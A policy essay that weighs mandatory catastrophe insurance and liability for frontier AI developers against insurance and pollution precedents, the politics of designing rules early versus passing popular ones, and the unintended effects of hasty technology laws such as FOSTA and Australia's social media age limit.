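Research on pollution insurance suggests that the size of the risk matters too. According to Trout, cover for small, frequent pollution has had a weak or even harmful effect, while cover for oil spills and leaking tanks has reduced harm. Some of Trout's evidence comes from the tank research, so it does not independently confirm that research.

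### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for an industry with a few large firms and very rare disasters. Utilities largely stayed out of the business at first because they could not buy affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plant operators to carry insurance and clarified who would be liable, and the government agreed to pay for some losses above the insured amount. The act also caps liability at the most insurance available to the industry, but *Catastrophic Liability* points out that this cap does not limit the harm itself.

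Insurers responded by pooling their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers. The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for those it considers riskier. Its ratings broadly agree with the government regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry mostly keeps private. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was 50 times lower, at once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate had been more accurate.

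This is impressive evidence that insurers can estimate a rare risk, but weaker evidence that they made plants safer. The government was inspecting the same plants and could shut them down, and the industry had its own safety body. If an insurer's ratings agree with the regulator's, the insurer may be finding problems the regulator would have fixed anyway.

The limits on cover also make the insurers' job easier. Adjusted for inflation, the pool's maximum cover has not risen substantially since 1957, so the insurers have never had to price the full cost of a meltdown. They also assess reactors, which change slowly, whereas an AI insurer might have to assess a new kind of system every few months.

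### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and computer failures, is the closest precedent in technology. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, uses it to argue against relying on insurers for AI safety. As Trout describes their argument, cyber insurers cannot measure how secure a client is, so they set premiums largely by crude facts such as its size and industry. Attackers keep changing their methods, so past claims are a poor guide to future losses. After a breach, insurers help clients hire lawyers who keep damaging findings secret, which reduces liability but makes the next attack harder to prevent. Policies also exclude many catastrophic losses. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with frontier AI.

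One of Trout's replies is that insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks a basic precaution, even if they can't put a price on that precaution. Cyber insurers have done this with multi-factor authentication (requiring a second proof of identity besides a password), and Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, also credits nervous insurers with making it standard. This works only when somebody knows which precautions to demand. According to Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Erin Kenneally says standard cyber controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest, since her company DLTASKOP aims to help insurers price AI, but the figure fits the general view that nobody yet has a reliable checklist for AI.

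Another reply is that even a crude premium makes a company pay more when it does more of something dangerous. A developer whose premium rises with how widely it deploys its models has a reason to deploy less, though no reason to deploy more safely. Deploying less has some value if competition is making developers move too fast. Trout adds that a government agency would have just as much trouble judging a developer's safety, since the industry employs nearly all the experts.

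Trout also defends cyber insurers' record on price. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers $3 billion, yet that year they paid out only 32.4 percent of what they collected in premiums. Losses jumped in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes to the pandemic, and then returned to normal. But this shows only that insurers charged enough, which they could do, helped by their exclusions, without making any client more secure. Trout accepts that the figures are little evidence of whether each client paid the right price. His replies are therefore strongest on whether insurance affects how much AI developers do, and weakest on whether it makes them more careful, which is what Schwarcz and Wolff mostly doubt.

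### The AI insurance market in late 2026

In late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, told the Financial Times that insurers saw AI as too much of a "black box". *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that a year later, AI exclusions were spreading through the policies that businesses buy against ordinary injury and professional mistakes. Kenneally told Hinton that insurers were removing AI from policies faster than they were adding it, and that most companies had not bought separate AI cover.

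The change is incomplete. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a report that found most insurers' policies still don't mention AI. This can help the client, because courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the client's favour. John Doyle, the chief executive of Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh is an insurance broker, so it also loses business when insurers stop offering cover.

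Insurers have good reason to fear AI even when each client's risk is small. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 million loss. It expects to pay an average of $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will hardly ever pay more than $200 million. But if all 1,000 businesses use the same model and one flaw causes all the losses at once, each year it has a 99 percent chance of paying nothing and a 1 percent chance of paying $10 billion. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second case.

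Most of this retreat concerns businesses that use AI. Catastrophes caused by frontier developers were already largely uninsured, because standard policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and limit what the insurer pays for any single claim. New specialists such as Testudo and Trout's employer have entered the market, but they would need far more capital to cover such losses. In Trout's conversations with insurers, a few seemed willing to offer frontier developers up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at an annual price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, whereas cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent. He expects that nobody would sell catastrophe cover much above $500 million.

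People also want different things from this market. In September 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposed four policy interventions to build a robust market. Allen wants insurance to speed up AI adoption, whereas a supporter of mandatory insurance for frontier developers wants it to slow adoption when the risk is too high. The two aims are compatible if premiums follow risk, since safe products would then spread faster and dangerous ones more slowly. They conflict if the government makes cover cheap for everyone.

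Riedenstein thinks insurers' retreat could improve safety. A business that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes will look for a better chatbot, and suppliers will have to improve their products. This reversal of moral hazard seems plausible for mistakes that hurt the business using the product, but it would do little about catastrophes that mostly hurt other people.

### Would a mandate create the missing cover?

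A duty to buy cover that nobody sells would halt frontier development. Trout calls such a halt a "pyrrhic victory", though some campaigners for a pause might welcome it. He wants the government to press developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers do not. He thinks a mutual would be cheaper and would invest more in safety, since its owners would share the savings.

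Suppose five developers each bought $2 billion of cover from a mutual insurer and paid 10 percent of that amount in premiums each year. The mutual would collect $1 billion annually, so one full claim would use up two years of premiums. If all five had copied the same flawed safety technique and failed together, the claims would equal ten years of premiums. The mutual would need a lot of capital from outside investors or from the developers. It would also belong to the companies whose overconfidence it was supposed to correct. Trout would require a high financial strength rating to stop members from setting premiums too low, so much would depend on whether rating agencies understood AI risk.

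Past cases suggest that governments can create such a market, but usually by taking on some of the risk. Nuclear insurers had a cap on liability and a promise of government backing. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly stopped covering terrorism until the government made them offer it again. In both cases, insurers started to model the risk seriously once they had to bear part of it.

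When the federal government required insurance for fuel tanks in 1988, private policies were expensive and hard to find, and station owners protested that many of them would go out of business. States responded with the flat-fee funds. A federal official said that administrators often paid for cleanups even when the owner had broken the safety rules, because owners and legislators saw payment as an entitlement. More than 30 states were still running such funds when Yin and colleagues published their study. If a requirement to insure against AI catastrophes took effect before anyone sold that insurance, legislators could likewise promise to pay for the losses in return for a fee unrelated to safety.

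## Gathering support for a finished design, and the cost of waiting

Supporters of the optimality-first approach expect to find a coalition once they have a finished design. Pollution policy is a good test of this because economists have long agreed on the basic design, which is to put a price on emissions and let each company find the cheapest way to cut them. Congress easily passed a plan of this kind in 1990, but Washington State voters rejected one that an economist put before them in 2016.

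### Two carbon votes in Washington State

Yoram Bauman, an economist, led the 2016 campaign. His proposal, Initiative 732, would have taxed carbon dioxide at $15 a ton, rising to $25 after six months and then gradually to $100. It was meant to be revenue-neutral, so the sales tax would have fallen from 6.5 to 5.5 percent, manufacturers would have paid almost no business tax, and low-income workers would have received a rebate. Bauman hoped this would appeal to moderates and conservatives as well as liberals.

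A few Republican legislators did support it, as did the Audubon Society and the climate scientist James Hansen. But Fortune (2016) reported that major environmental groups opposed it, including some that a year earlier had backed the governor's own plan to make polluters pay. The state's labour federation also opposed it. The Washington Environmental Council thought a carbon law needed a broad and powerful coalition, both to pass and to survive the oil industry's later attempts to repeal it. Bauman had written the policy before he had such a coalition.

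Two years later the coalition wrote the policy, Initiative 1631, but voters rejected it too. According to High Country News, the coalition included environmental groups, labour unions and campaigners for racial and economic justice. The initiative's fee also started at $15 a ton, but the state would have spent the money, mostly on clean energy, forests and water. Just before the vote, *Resources*, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, argued that the initiative wasn't primarily a carbon tax, because the spending mattered more than the price.

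| | 2016 tax | 2018 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed it | An economist's campaign | A progressive coalition |
| Use of the money | Cuts in other taxes | Mostly environmental projects |
| Voted yes | 40.75% | 43.44% |
| Spending in support | $3.2 million | $16.4 million |
| Spending against | $1.4 million | $31.6 million |

Building the coalition first therefore gained less than three percentage points. The true gain may have been larger, since opponents spent 22 times as much in 2018 as in 2016. *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019) compares the votes by precinct and finds that the 2018 version did 3.3 points better in liberal precincts and 0.7 points worse in conservative ones. Ideology, inferred from votes on matters such as gun laws and the minimum wage, explained about 90 percent of the variation between precincts. The tax cuts meant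 to win over the average voter hardly did so. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the carbon tax would have cost $266 per person per year, and voters gave little weight to what they would get back.

Polls had been much more encouraging. In 2018, 68 percent of Americans said they supported making fossil-fuel companies pay a carbon tax. Anderson and colleagues surveyed 3,000 people nationwide during that year's election and found that support for the fee was 20 points lower in Washington than among similar people elsewhere. They found no such gap for eleven other environmental policies, so they attribute the gap on the fee to the campaigns. A 20-point fall would reduce support for the independent AI safety standards in Quinnipiac's September poll from 86 to 66 percent, though a campaign about AI might reduce support by more or less than one about energy bills.

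Washington's legislature passed a carbon price anyway in 2021, as a cap on emissions with permits that companies buy, and the state spends the proceeds. When opponents forced a vote on repealing it in 2024, an early poll had repeal ahead by 41 percent to 31, but 62 percent of voters chose to keep the law. The state's voters had kept a carbon price after rejecting one twice in a row. This supports passing something early, but it is also a warning, because a bad law would presumably be somewhat harder to repeal too.

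### What the acid rain law gave away

Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations causes acid rain. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 capped these emissions and divided the total into one-ton allowances, which power companies could trade. Economists had been writing about tradable permits since the 1960s. The environmentalists and economists who promoted the idea in the late 1980s worked with President George H. W. Bush's staff, and the Senate passed the amendments by 89 votes to 11.

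But the design gained support more because its old opponents left their posts than because they changed their minds. Ronald Reagan had resisted acid rain controls as president. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, had led the Senate's Democrats through most of the 1980s and kept such bills from passing. In 1989 Bush replaced Reagan, and George Mitchell of Maine, a state where acid rain fell, replaced Byrd as leader.

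Congress still had to make concessions to win votes. It gave nearly all the allowances to power companies free instead of auctioning them. Power stations in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio got an extra 200,000 allowances a year in the programme's first phase. Another 3.5 million went mainly to plants that installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, so a plant could keep buying high-sulphur coal from local mines. Paul Joskow and Richard Schmalensee trace many more of these favours in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (1998). Byrd's amendment to compensate miners who lost their jobs failed by one vote.

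Most of this did little damage to the design. Suppose an allowance sells for $150 and a plant can remove a ton of sulphur dioxide for $100. The plant gains $50 by removing the ton and selling the allowance, whether it bought the allowance or got it free. Giving allowances away changed who was richer, but not which reductions were worth making. The scrubber bonus was an exception, because it paid for one particular way of cutting emissions. Between 1990 and 2004, sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations fell by 36 percent, while the stations generated 25 percent more electricity from coal. Part of that fall was due to cheaper rail transport of low-sulphur coal from Wyoming.

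Advocates of mandatory AI insurance could likewise bargain away some parts of it but not others. In the earlier worked example, a fully insured developer saves $100 million a year in premiums by taking a $50 million precaution. A flat premium subsidy of $60 million a year would not change that saving, although it might keep in business a developer that ought to stop. A liability cap of $5 billion would cut the saving to $25 million, so the developer would skip the precaution. Anyone who expects to bargain over a design should work out such effects beforehand, which is one of the better arguments for doing the design work early.

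### Being ready when attention comes

The political scientist John Kingdon sought to explain why ideas can wait for decades and then pass in months. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed officials, lobbyists and experts in American health and transport policy over four years. He concluded that three things develop more or less separately: a problem gets attention, perhaps after a crash or a bad statistic; specialists work on proposals, often with no particular crisis in mind; and the politics change, through an election or a shift in the national mood. A "policy window" opens when the three come together, and it can close within weeks.

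When a policy window opens, officials do not have time to design a policy. They take an existing proposal, and someone who has spent years promoting one presents it as a solution to the new problem. Wentworth similarly expected congressional offices to go looking for drafts.

Kingdon's account supports designing a rule in advance, but not in private. In his interviews, the proposals that survived were ones that specialists considered workable and that fitted the values and budgets of the people who would have to pass them. Advocates spent years getting others used to an idea, which he called "softening up". Bauman's tax had plenty of technical merit but too little softening up. Advocates also can't schedule a policy window, which may depend on an election or an accident, so a design-first advocate who promises to gather support "in three years" is guessing when one will open.

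### A race against the industry's influence

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that the chance of passing a good rule usually falls while lawmakers wait. Lawmakers do not yet know what the best AI rules are, and they learn mostly by watching people use the technology, which requires the industry to grow. But a growing industry also gains political influence, and by the time lawmakers have identified the right rule, the companies may be strong enough to stop it. As a warning, he cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

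The first companies to grow may use their influence against rivals as well as regulators. If a newcomer has a different and better technical approach, the established firms can lobby for standards that favour their own. Newcomers will then find it less risky to copy the established approach. For AI this could be dangerous as well as inefficient, since the first approach may not be the easiest to make safe.

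Callander's model has no numbers, so we cannot use it to tell how fast either side is moving. He says an industry's power depends on how many votes it can deliver, how much money it has, where its voters live and how sympathetic the public is. AI companies have far more money in 2026 than they did in 2023, but the public likes them less, and candidates have found that the industry's donations can embarrass them. The companies' influence may have grown more slowly than their revenues. Learning by watching does not help with a catastrophe that nobody could recover from, because the lesson would come too late.

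Callander recommends combining parts of both strategies. Congress could give authority over AI to an independent agency now, before the industry is strong enough to prevent it, and let the agency work out the substance later. He acknowledges that the industry might then capture the agency, but thinks a new body devoted to AI would be harder to capture. He also suggests keeping the parts of the industry with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and the most popular products, so that no one company has every ingredient of political power.

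### Early measures that create supporters

Climate researchers have studied a third way to get a good rule, which is to start with measures that create allies for it. In *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015), Jonas Meckling and colleagues found that most places with a carbon price had first supported renewable energy, for example by guaranteeing a price for solar and wind power. Economists generally consider this a more expensive way to cut emissions than a carbon price. But it gives money to identifiable companies and their workers, who then have a reason to lobby for stricter climate policy. Michael Pahle and colleagues add, in *Sequencing to Ratchet up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), that early support can bring costs down, as German subsidies helped do for solar panels. A tougher rule then costs voters less than it would have at the start.

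This is the best evidence for passing palatable rules first, but the order of the policies alone does not prove that one led to the other. A country with a strong green movement would probably adopt both anyway. The companies that early subsidies create may also fight to keep the subsidies after they stop being useful.

The early climate measures worked politically because voters liked them and, more importantly, because some people's incomes came to depend on the next step. Few of the popular AI restrictions have this effect. A classroom ban or a pause on data centres employs hardly anyone who would profit from a rule about frontier models. Mandatory audits would create such a group, as would mandatory insurance, even for a modest amount, because auditors and underwriters would want the market to grow. They might also lobby to keep a bad version of the requirement, as owners did with the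 flat-fee fuel tank funds. On this reasoning, advocates should choose their first measure by asking Acemoglu and Robinson's question of who will be stronger once it is law.

### Pushing too early

Anton Leicht, who works on AI policy at the think tank KIRA, thinks the first round of campaigning made later rules harder to pass. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), he writes that safety advocates saw a policy window in the two years after ChatGPT appeared and tried to use it to get rules for technologies that did not yet exist. To justify strict rules, they had to describe frightening possibilities. Politicians remembered these but forgot the caveats, and some came away thinking AI-assisted bioweapons were a more urgent threat than the evidence of the time supported. The advocates lost credibility when tests suggested that the immediate risk was limited.

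Leicht also objected that a rule against a future danger imposes paperwork at once but has benefits that nobody can see for years. Such a rule also unites its opponents. Critics of California's SB 1047 mostly kept opposing the bill after its supporters made large concessions, and he expected them to organise faster next time because they now knew one another. He was not convinced that two years of effort had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 any more likely. He would have used that time to build and protect bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which gain expertise without provoking much opposition.

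Leicht acknowledges that his argument is weaker if dangerous systems arrive suddenly, with no smaller accidents first to change people's minds. Events since then have given his argument mixed support. The American institute proved less sheltered than he hoped: in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it, dropping "safety" from the title. Three states have passed laws for frontier developers, and by autumn 2026 members of both parties were sponsoring federal bills. So the early campaigns did not prevent later progress on regulation, although it is impossible to know whether there would have been more without them. The change of mood in 2026 followed real incidents, which is roughly the timing he recommended.

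Green-Lowe disagrees about what went wrong. He blames advocates for working through the Biden administration, which put their ideas into an executive order with no Republican support. He thinks the order did little to reduce catastrophic risk, because a company could report alarming test results and still release its model, and that the order made later laws harder to pass. He advises advocates to insist on sponsors from both parties and to accept a refusal from legislators instead of going around them. He found that Republican staff in 2025 were waiting for their party to take a position on catastrophic risk more than they were hostile to the subject.

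He also denies that waiting would teach advocates much. He argues that the incentives that push companies to release early are well understood, and that the hard part is the political work of changing them, which people learn by doing. But he was not especially hopeful that Congress would pass his group's bill at once. The group mainly planned to have the text ready, talk to people about it and prepare for a crisis. That is close to Kingdon's advice, and Leicht could accept most of it. He and Leicht still disagree about whether to ask for a vote before the crisis.

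### Who wants AI liability, and what they mean by it

In late 2026, liability had the most political backing of any part of the insurance design, some of it from people who oppose nearly every other AI rule. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that laboratories could not announce a 10 percent chance of extinction and then ask the government to relieve them of liability. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* that Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face hack. Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, both argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

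Existing law may not do what they say. Ryan Calo, a law professor, says in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence while the industry is still working out what reasonable care means. Courts have hardly begun to decide how to divide the blame between the company that trained a model and the customer who gave it instructions.

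Several members of Congress want to change the law. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would set civil and criminal penalties for hacking by AI agents, Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. When Hawley announced his plans, he said developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). At Hawley's hearing, law professor Paul Ohm asked for strict liability instead. On October 7, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The SAFE AI Act, a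 broader draft, would also make developers liable for some harm to third parties.

Recklessness is a much weaker standard than the one Weil's insurance scheme needs. A company is reckless if it knows about a serious risk and ignores it. If only a tenth of the expected harm in the worked example came from conduct that a victim could prove was reckless, the $50 million precaution would save the developer only about $10 million a year in premiums, and the developer would not take it. A recklessness standard would also be little use against the developer McCluskey worried about, who sincerely believes the system is safe.

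| Who | When a developer should pay | New safety rules as well? |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent and Sacks | When existing law requires it | No |
| Hawley | When its design was reckless | Yes, including federal testing |
| Trahan | When its agents harm third parties, with an easier route to court | Yes |
| Weil | Whenever its system causes harm, with insurance to guarantee payment | Yes, for risks insurers cannot cover |

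Even the word "liability" can refer to opposite policies. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, distinguishes between suing companies for harm, giving them immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure, and compensating victims regardless of fault. Ball's 2025 draft law would "clarify and reinforce the common law" (the rules judges develop case by case) and combine it with a three-year "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, objects to this sort of trade. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026), he complains that some on the libertarian right present liability as a reason not to regulate, when aviation has both liability and regulation. When Hawley asked in 2023 why Congress didn't just let people sue,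 Marcus told him that litigation can take a decade.

Developers and their investors tend to favour existing liability law. The venture capital firm a16z argues that courts can adapt it to harmful uses of AI, and that audits and assessments would burden start-ups more than their richer competitors. One "light-touch" federal framework that The Fulcrum describes would not hold developers responsible for other people's misuse. OpenAI responded to Hawley's hearing by promising to work on federal legislation that raises "the safety bar", a promise that includes no commitment on liability. An insurance requirement might also divide the industry, since Google could afford a large premium that a start-up could not.

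The forum essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* suggests that companies would struggle to campaign against strict liability without admitting that their models can do harm. But they can avoid that admission by saying they accept responsibility under existing law, as a16z more or less does, and voters may not notice how this differs from strict liability.

Insurers are not obvious allies either. A mandate would bring them customers, but many are removing AI from their policies, and their trade associations have campaigned for years against what they call "legal system abuse". They would probably want caps on liability or government backing first, as nuclear insurers did. Trial lawyers gain from rules that make cases easier to win and from defendants with enough insurance to pay. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that existing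 consumer and product law can already do much of the regulating while Washington is in gridlock. He would lose business under an immunity deal and has little reason to wait for an optimal statute.

These people support different policies, but most of them, including Bessent, Hawley, Marcus and the trial lawyers, reject a general shield from liability for AI companies. That helps supporters of mandatory insurance, because immunity would leave insurers with nothing to cover. But this shared opposition is not a majority for strict liability, and a duty to buy insurance is the sort of new rule that Sacks and Bessent say is unnecessary. An advocate could hold them to their word by asking how a company with $2 billion would take responsibility for a $20 billion accident, though they might answer that the largest developers can pay.

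### Putting numbers on the choice

Whether to wait depends on how likely each rule is to pass, how much good it would do each year and how many years it would be in force. Multiplying these together gives a rough score. In an invented example, a popular rule has a 50 percent chance of passing now and would bring 2 units of benefit a year. A better-designed rule would bring 6 units a year, but it needs three years of preparation and then has a 25 percent chance of passing.

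| | Over ten years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Popular rule, worth 2 a year | 0.5 × 2 × 10 = 10 | 0.5 × 2 × 5 = 5 |
| Better rule, worth 6 a year | 0.25 × 6 × 7 = 10.5 | 0.25 × 6 × 2 = 3 |
| Popular rule, if it does harm of 1 a year | 0.5 × −1 × 10 = −5 | 0.5 × −1 × 5 = −2.5 |

The two rules score about the same over ten years, with a tie at nine years, and the popular one is clearly ahead over five. Someone who expects the most dangerous systems to arrive soon should therefore care more about speed. But if the popular rule does slight harm, the better rule scores higher over both periods. Over five years, the popular rule must be worth at least 1.2 units a year to be the preferable choice. If Callander is right and the industry's growth lowers the better rule's chance from 25 to 15 percent, its ten-year score falls to 6.3.

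Advocates can also try for both by pressing for the popular rule now and the better one in three years, with the better one replacing the popular one if it passes. If the first attempt has no effect on the second, the ten-year score is 18.75. If passing the popular rule makes the better one impossible, as Dickens fears, the score is still 15.25, well above the 10.5 from waiting, because a rule worth 2 units a year for ten years is more valuable than a one-in-four chance of a better rule later. These scores ignore the cost of running two campaigns and the possibility that a failed first attempt hardens the opposition, as Leicht fears.

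If passing the popular rule would completely block the better one, waiting becomes the right choice once the better rule is worth more than about 11.4 units a year, nearly six times as much as the popular one. Someone who thinks only an international ban would prevent extinction may well believe the ratio is higher than that. But people who think both rules would reduce the risk somewhat, and differ mainly in cost, have little reason to wait.

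## Unintended effects of technology laws passed in haste

With the invented numbers above, a popular rule scores lower than waiting if it does even slight harm. People who distrust quick rules think harm is likely, and point to technology laws that legislators rushed through and later regretted. Five well-known cases help test that claim: an American law against online sex trafficking, a New York City law on hiring software, Australia's age limit for social media, Colorado's AI Act and Italy's block on ChatGPT.

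Haste should be defined so that anyone can check for it. A law is hasty if it passes within a few days of its introduction, receives few hearings, has no published estimate of its effects, or gives people little time to prepare. An unintended effect is one that the drafters neither sought nor accepted. For example, blocking ChatGPT is meant to stop people from using it, so that result is intended even if some people dislike it.

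A law can go wrong by having no effect, by harming people it wasn't meant to affect, or by defeating its own aim. Having no effect is the least serious of these, unless the law takes the place of a better one.

| Measure | Introduction to final passage | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| US trafficking law (FOSTA) | 352 days | 3 weeks |
| New York City's hiring law | 622 days | About 20 months until enforcement |
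| Australia's social media age limit | 8 days | About a year |
| Colorado's AI Act | 28 days | About 21 months planned |
| Italy's ChatGPT block | No bill, only a regulator's order | None |

### A trafficking law that prosecutors hardly used

In 2018 Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) to stop websites from profiting from sex trafficking. The law made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution, and it removed part of the immunity that American websites have for what their users post. Committees in both chambers held hearings in 2017, before the House combined two bills into the final text on February 27, 2018. The Senate passed that text 22 days later.

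*Sex Trafficking* (2021), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that prosecutors had rarely charged anyone with the new crime. Between 2014 and 2020 they brought at least 11 cases against people who controlled such websites, mostly under older racketeering and money-laundering laws. By March 2021 they had brought one case for FOSTA's aggravated offence, and no victim had received restitution under it. One person had sued for $26 million in damages under the new provision, and the court dismissed the case.

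Many of the websites moved their servers and registrations abroad, where American investigators may wait months or years for evidence. Backpage, the largest site, had generally answered legal requests. According to a 2019 FBI document that GAO cites, the bureau became much less able to find victims and traffickers after Backpage closed.

If FOSTA drove commercial sex websites abroad, it defeated its own aim. But federal authorities seized Backpage five days before FOSTA became law, and GAO concluded that nobody can separate the effects of the two events. The seizure alone gave other website owners a good reason to move their sites abroad. Congress could also have foreseen that the trade would move, because buyers and sellers went to Backpage when Craigslist closed its adult section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general.

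The harm to bystanders is easier to trace to FOSTA. Craigslist shut its ordinary personal ads within two days of the Senate vote, citing the bill, two weeks before the seizure of Backpage. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* cites studies suggesting that sex workers probably faced more danger, because some who had advertised online had to work on the street. FOSTA's effects are harder to separate from the loss of Backpage in those studies than in the Craigslist example. *FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021), a law review article, finds that the law's practical effects far exceeded its legal ones. A website that can't cheaply tell illegal posts from legal ones may remove both, even if prosecutors never use the law.

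### A hiring law that employers could opt out of

New York City's Local Law 144 was supposed to expose bias in software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must get an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish it, and tell applicants that they use the software. The city council took 20 months to pass the law, and the city then postponed enforcement until July 2023.

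For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the bias audits and notices required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, so fewer than 5 percent had posted an audit. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only software that replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does so. An employer with an embarrassing audit could decide that it never needed one and leave it unpublished. The published audits would then make hiring software look fairer than it is.

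*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective system of audits. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of the software so much that most companies thought theirs was exempt. The extra months before the law took effect gave lobbyists more time to narrow the definition, which fits Callander's warning about waiting.

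Enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller's auditors called it "ineffective" in December 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the auditors found at least 17 in the same group. None of this work measured whether employers discriminate less, but the law can't have made much difference when so few of them act on it. The city could improve its inspections without changing the law, but narrowing the exemption would take a new vote or new rules.

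### Australia's eight-day law

In November 2024, Australia's parliament took eight days to pass a social media age limit meant to protect children's wellbeing. Before the vote, a committee took public submissions for about a day and held one short hearing. Since December 10, 2025, the law has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. It does not penalize children or parents.

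eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, surveyed more than 4,000 children and parents just before the limit took effect, and about 1,000 of them again three months afterwards. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, a drop of about a fifth. The children were also a few months older by the second survey, which would normally mean more accounts, so the true effect may be slightly larger.

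Most children noticed little change in their wellbeing or offline activities. Half of those who still had an account said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Eighteen percent said it had misjudged their age, and 37 percent had listed their age as 16 or over, so few needed a more elaborate workaround.

Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a smaller study in the British Medical Journal, which followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. More than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. This is compatible with eSafety's lower figure, since its participants were older on average than those in the eSafety survey and some used fake accounts or other people's. Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 and rose among those over 16. The older group gives a rough idea of what would have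 happened without the limit, but 408 participants are too few to measure small differences between age groups reliably.

The clearest unintended effect was a rise, from 23.3 to 33.3 percent, in the share of parents who didn't know that their child had used social media in the previous four weeks. eSafety found this rise only among parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12. A child who has to hide an account may be less likely to tell a parent about a frightening message. Children also used messaging services and online games more. The law covers neither, so its drafters presumably accepted some of this increase.

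One encouraging sign was that the share of children who agreed that most children their age use social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 percent. If children want accounts partly because their friends have them, the effect could grow. Sky News' *Most Australian teens still on social media despite landmark ban* (2026) reports that the government responded to the weak start within about six months by planning tougher enforcement, including a doubled maximum penalty. That addresses the main cause of the disappointing results, platforms' failure to check ages, but doesn't help the parents.

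### The Colorado law that never took effect

In May 2024, Colorado's legislature passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, 28 days after a senator introduced it. The law required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in important decisions about jobs, housing, education and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and immediately started asking for changes.

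Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the legislature tried twice to reform the law and failed. Several competing bills died in 2025, and legislators could agree only to postpone the law's start from February to June 30, 2026. Polis set up a working group in October 2025, and the legislature adopted its March 2026 proposal almost word for word. Polis signed the new law on May 14, 2026, two years after the original.

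By then the old law had few defenders in government. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to stop it, and the state's attorney general had confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer.

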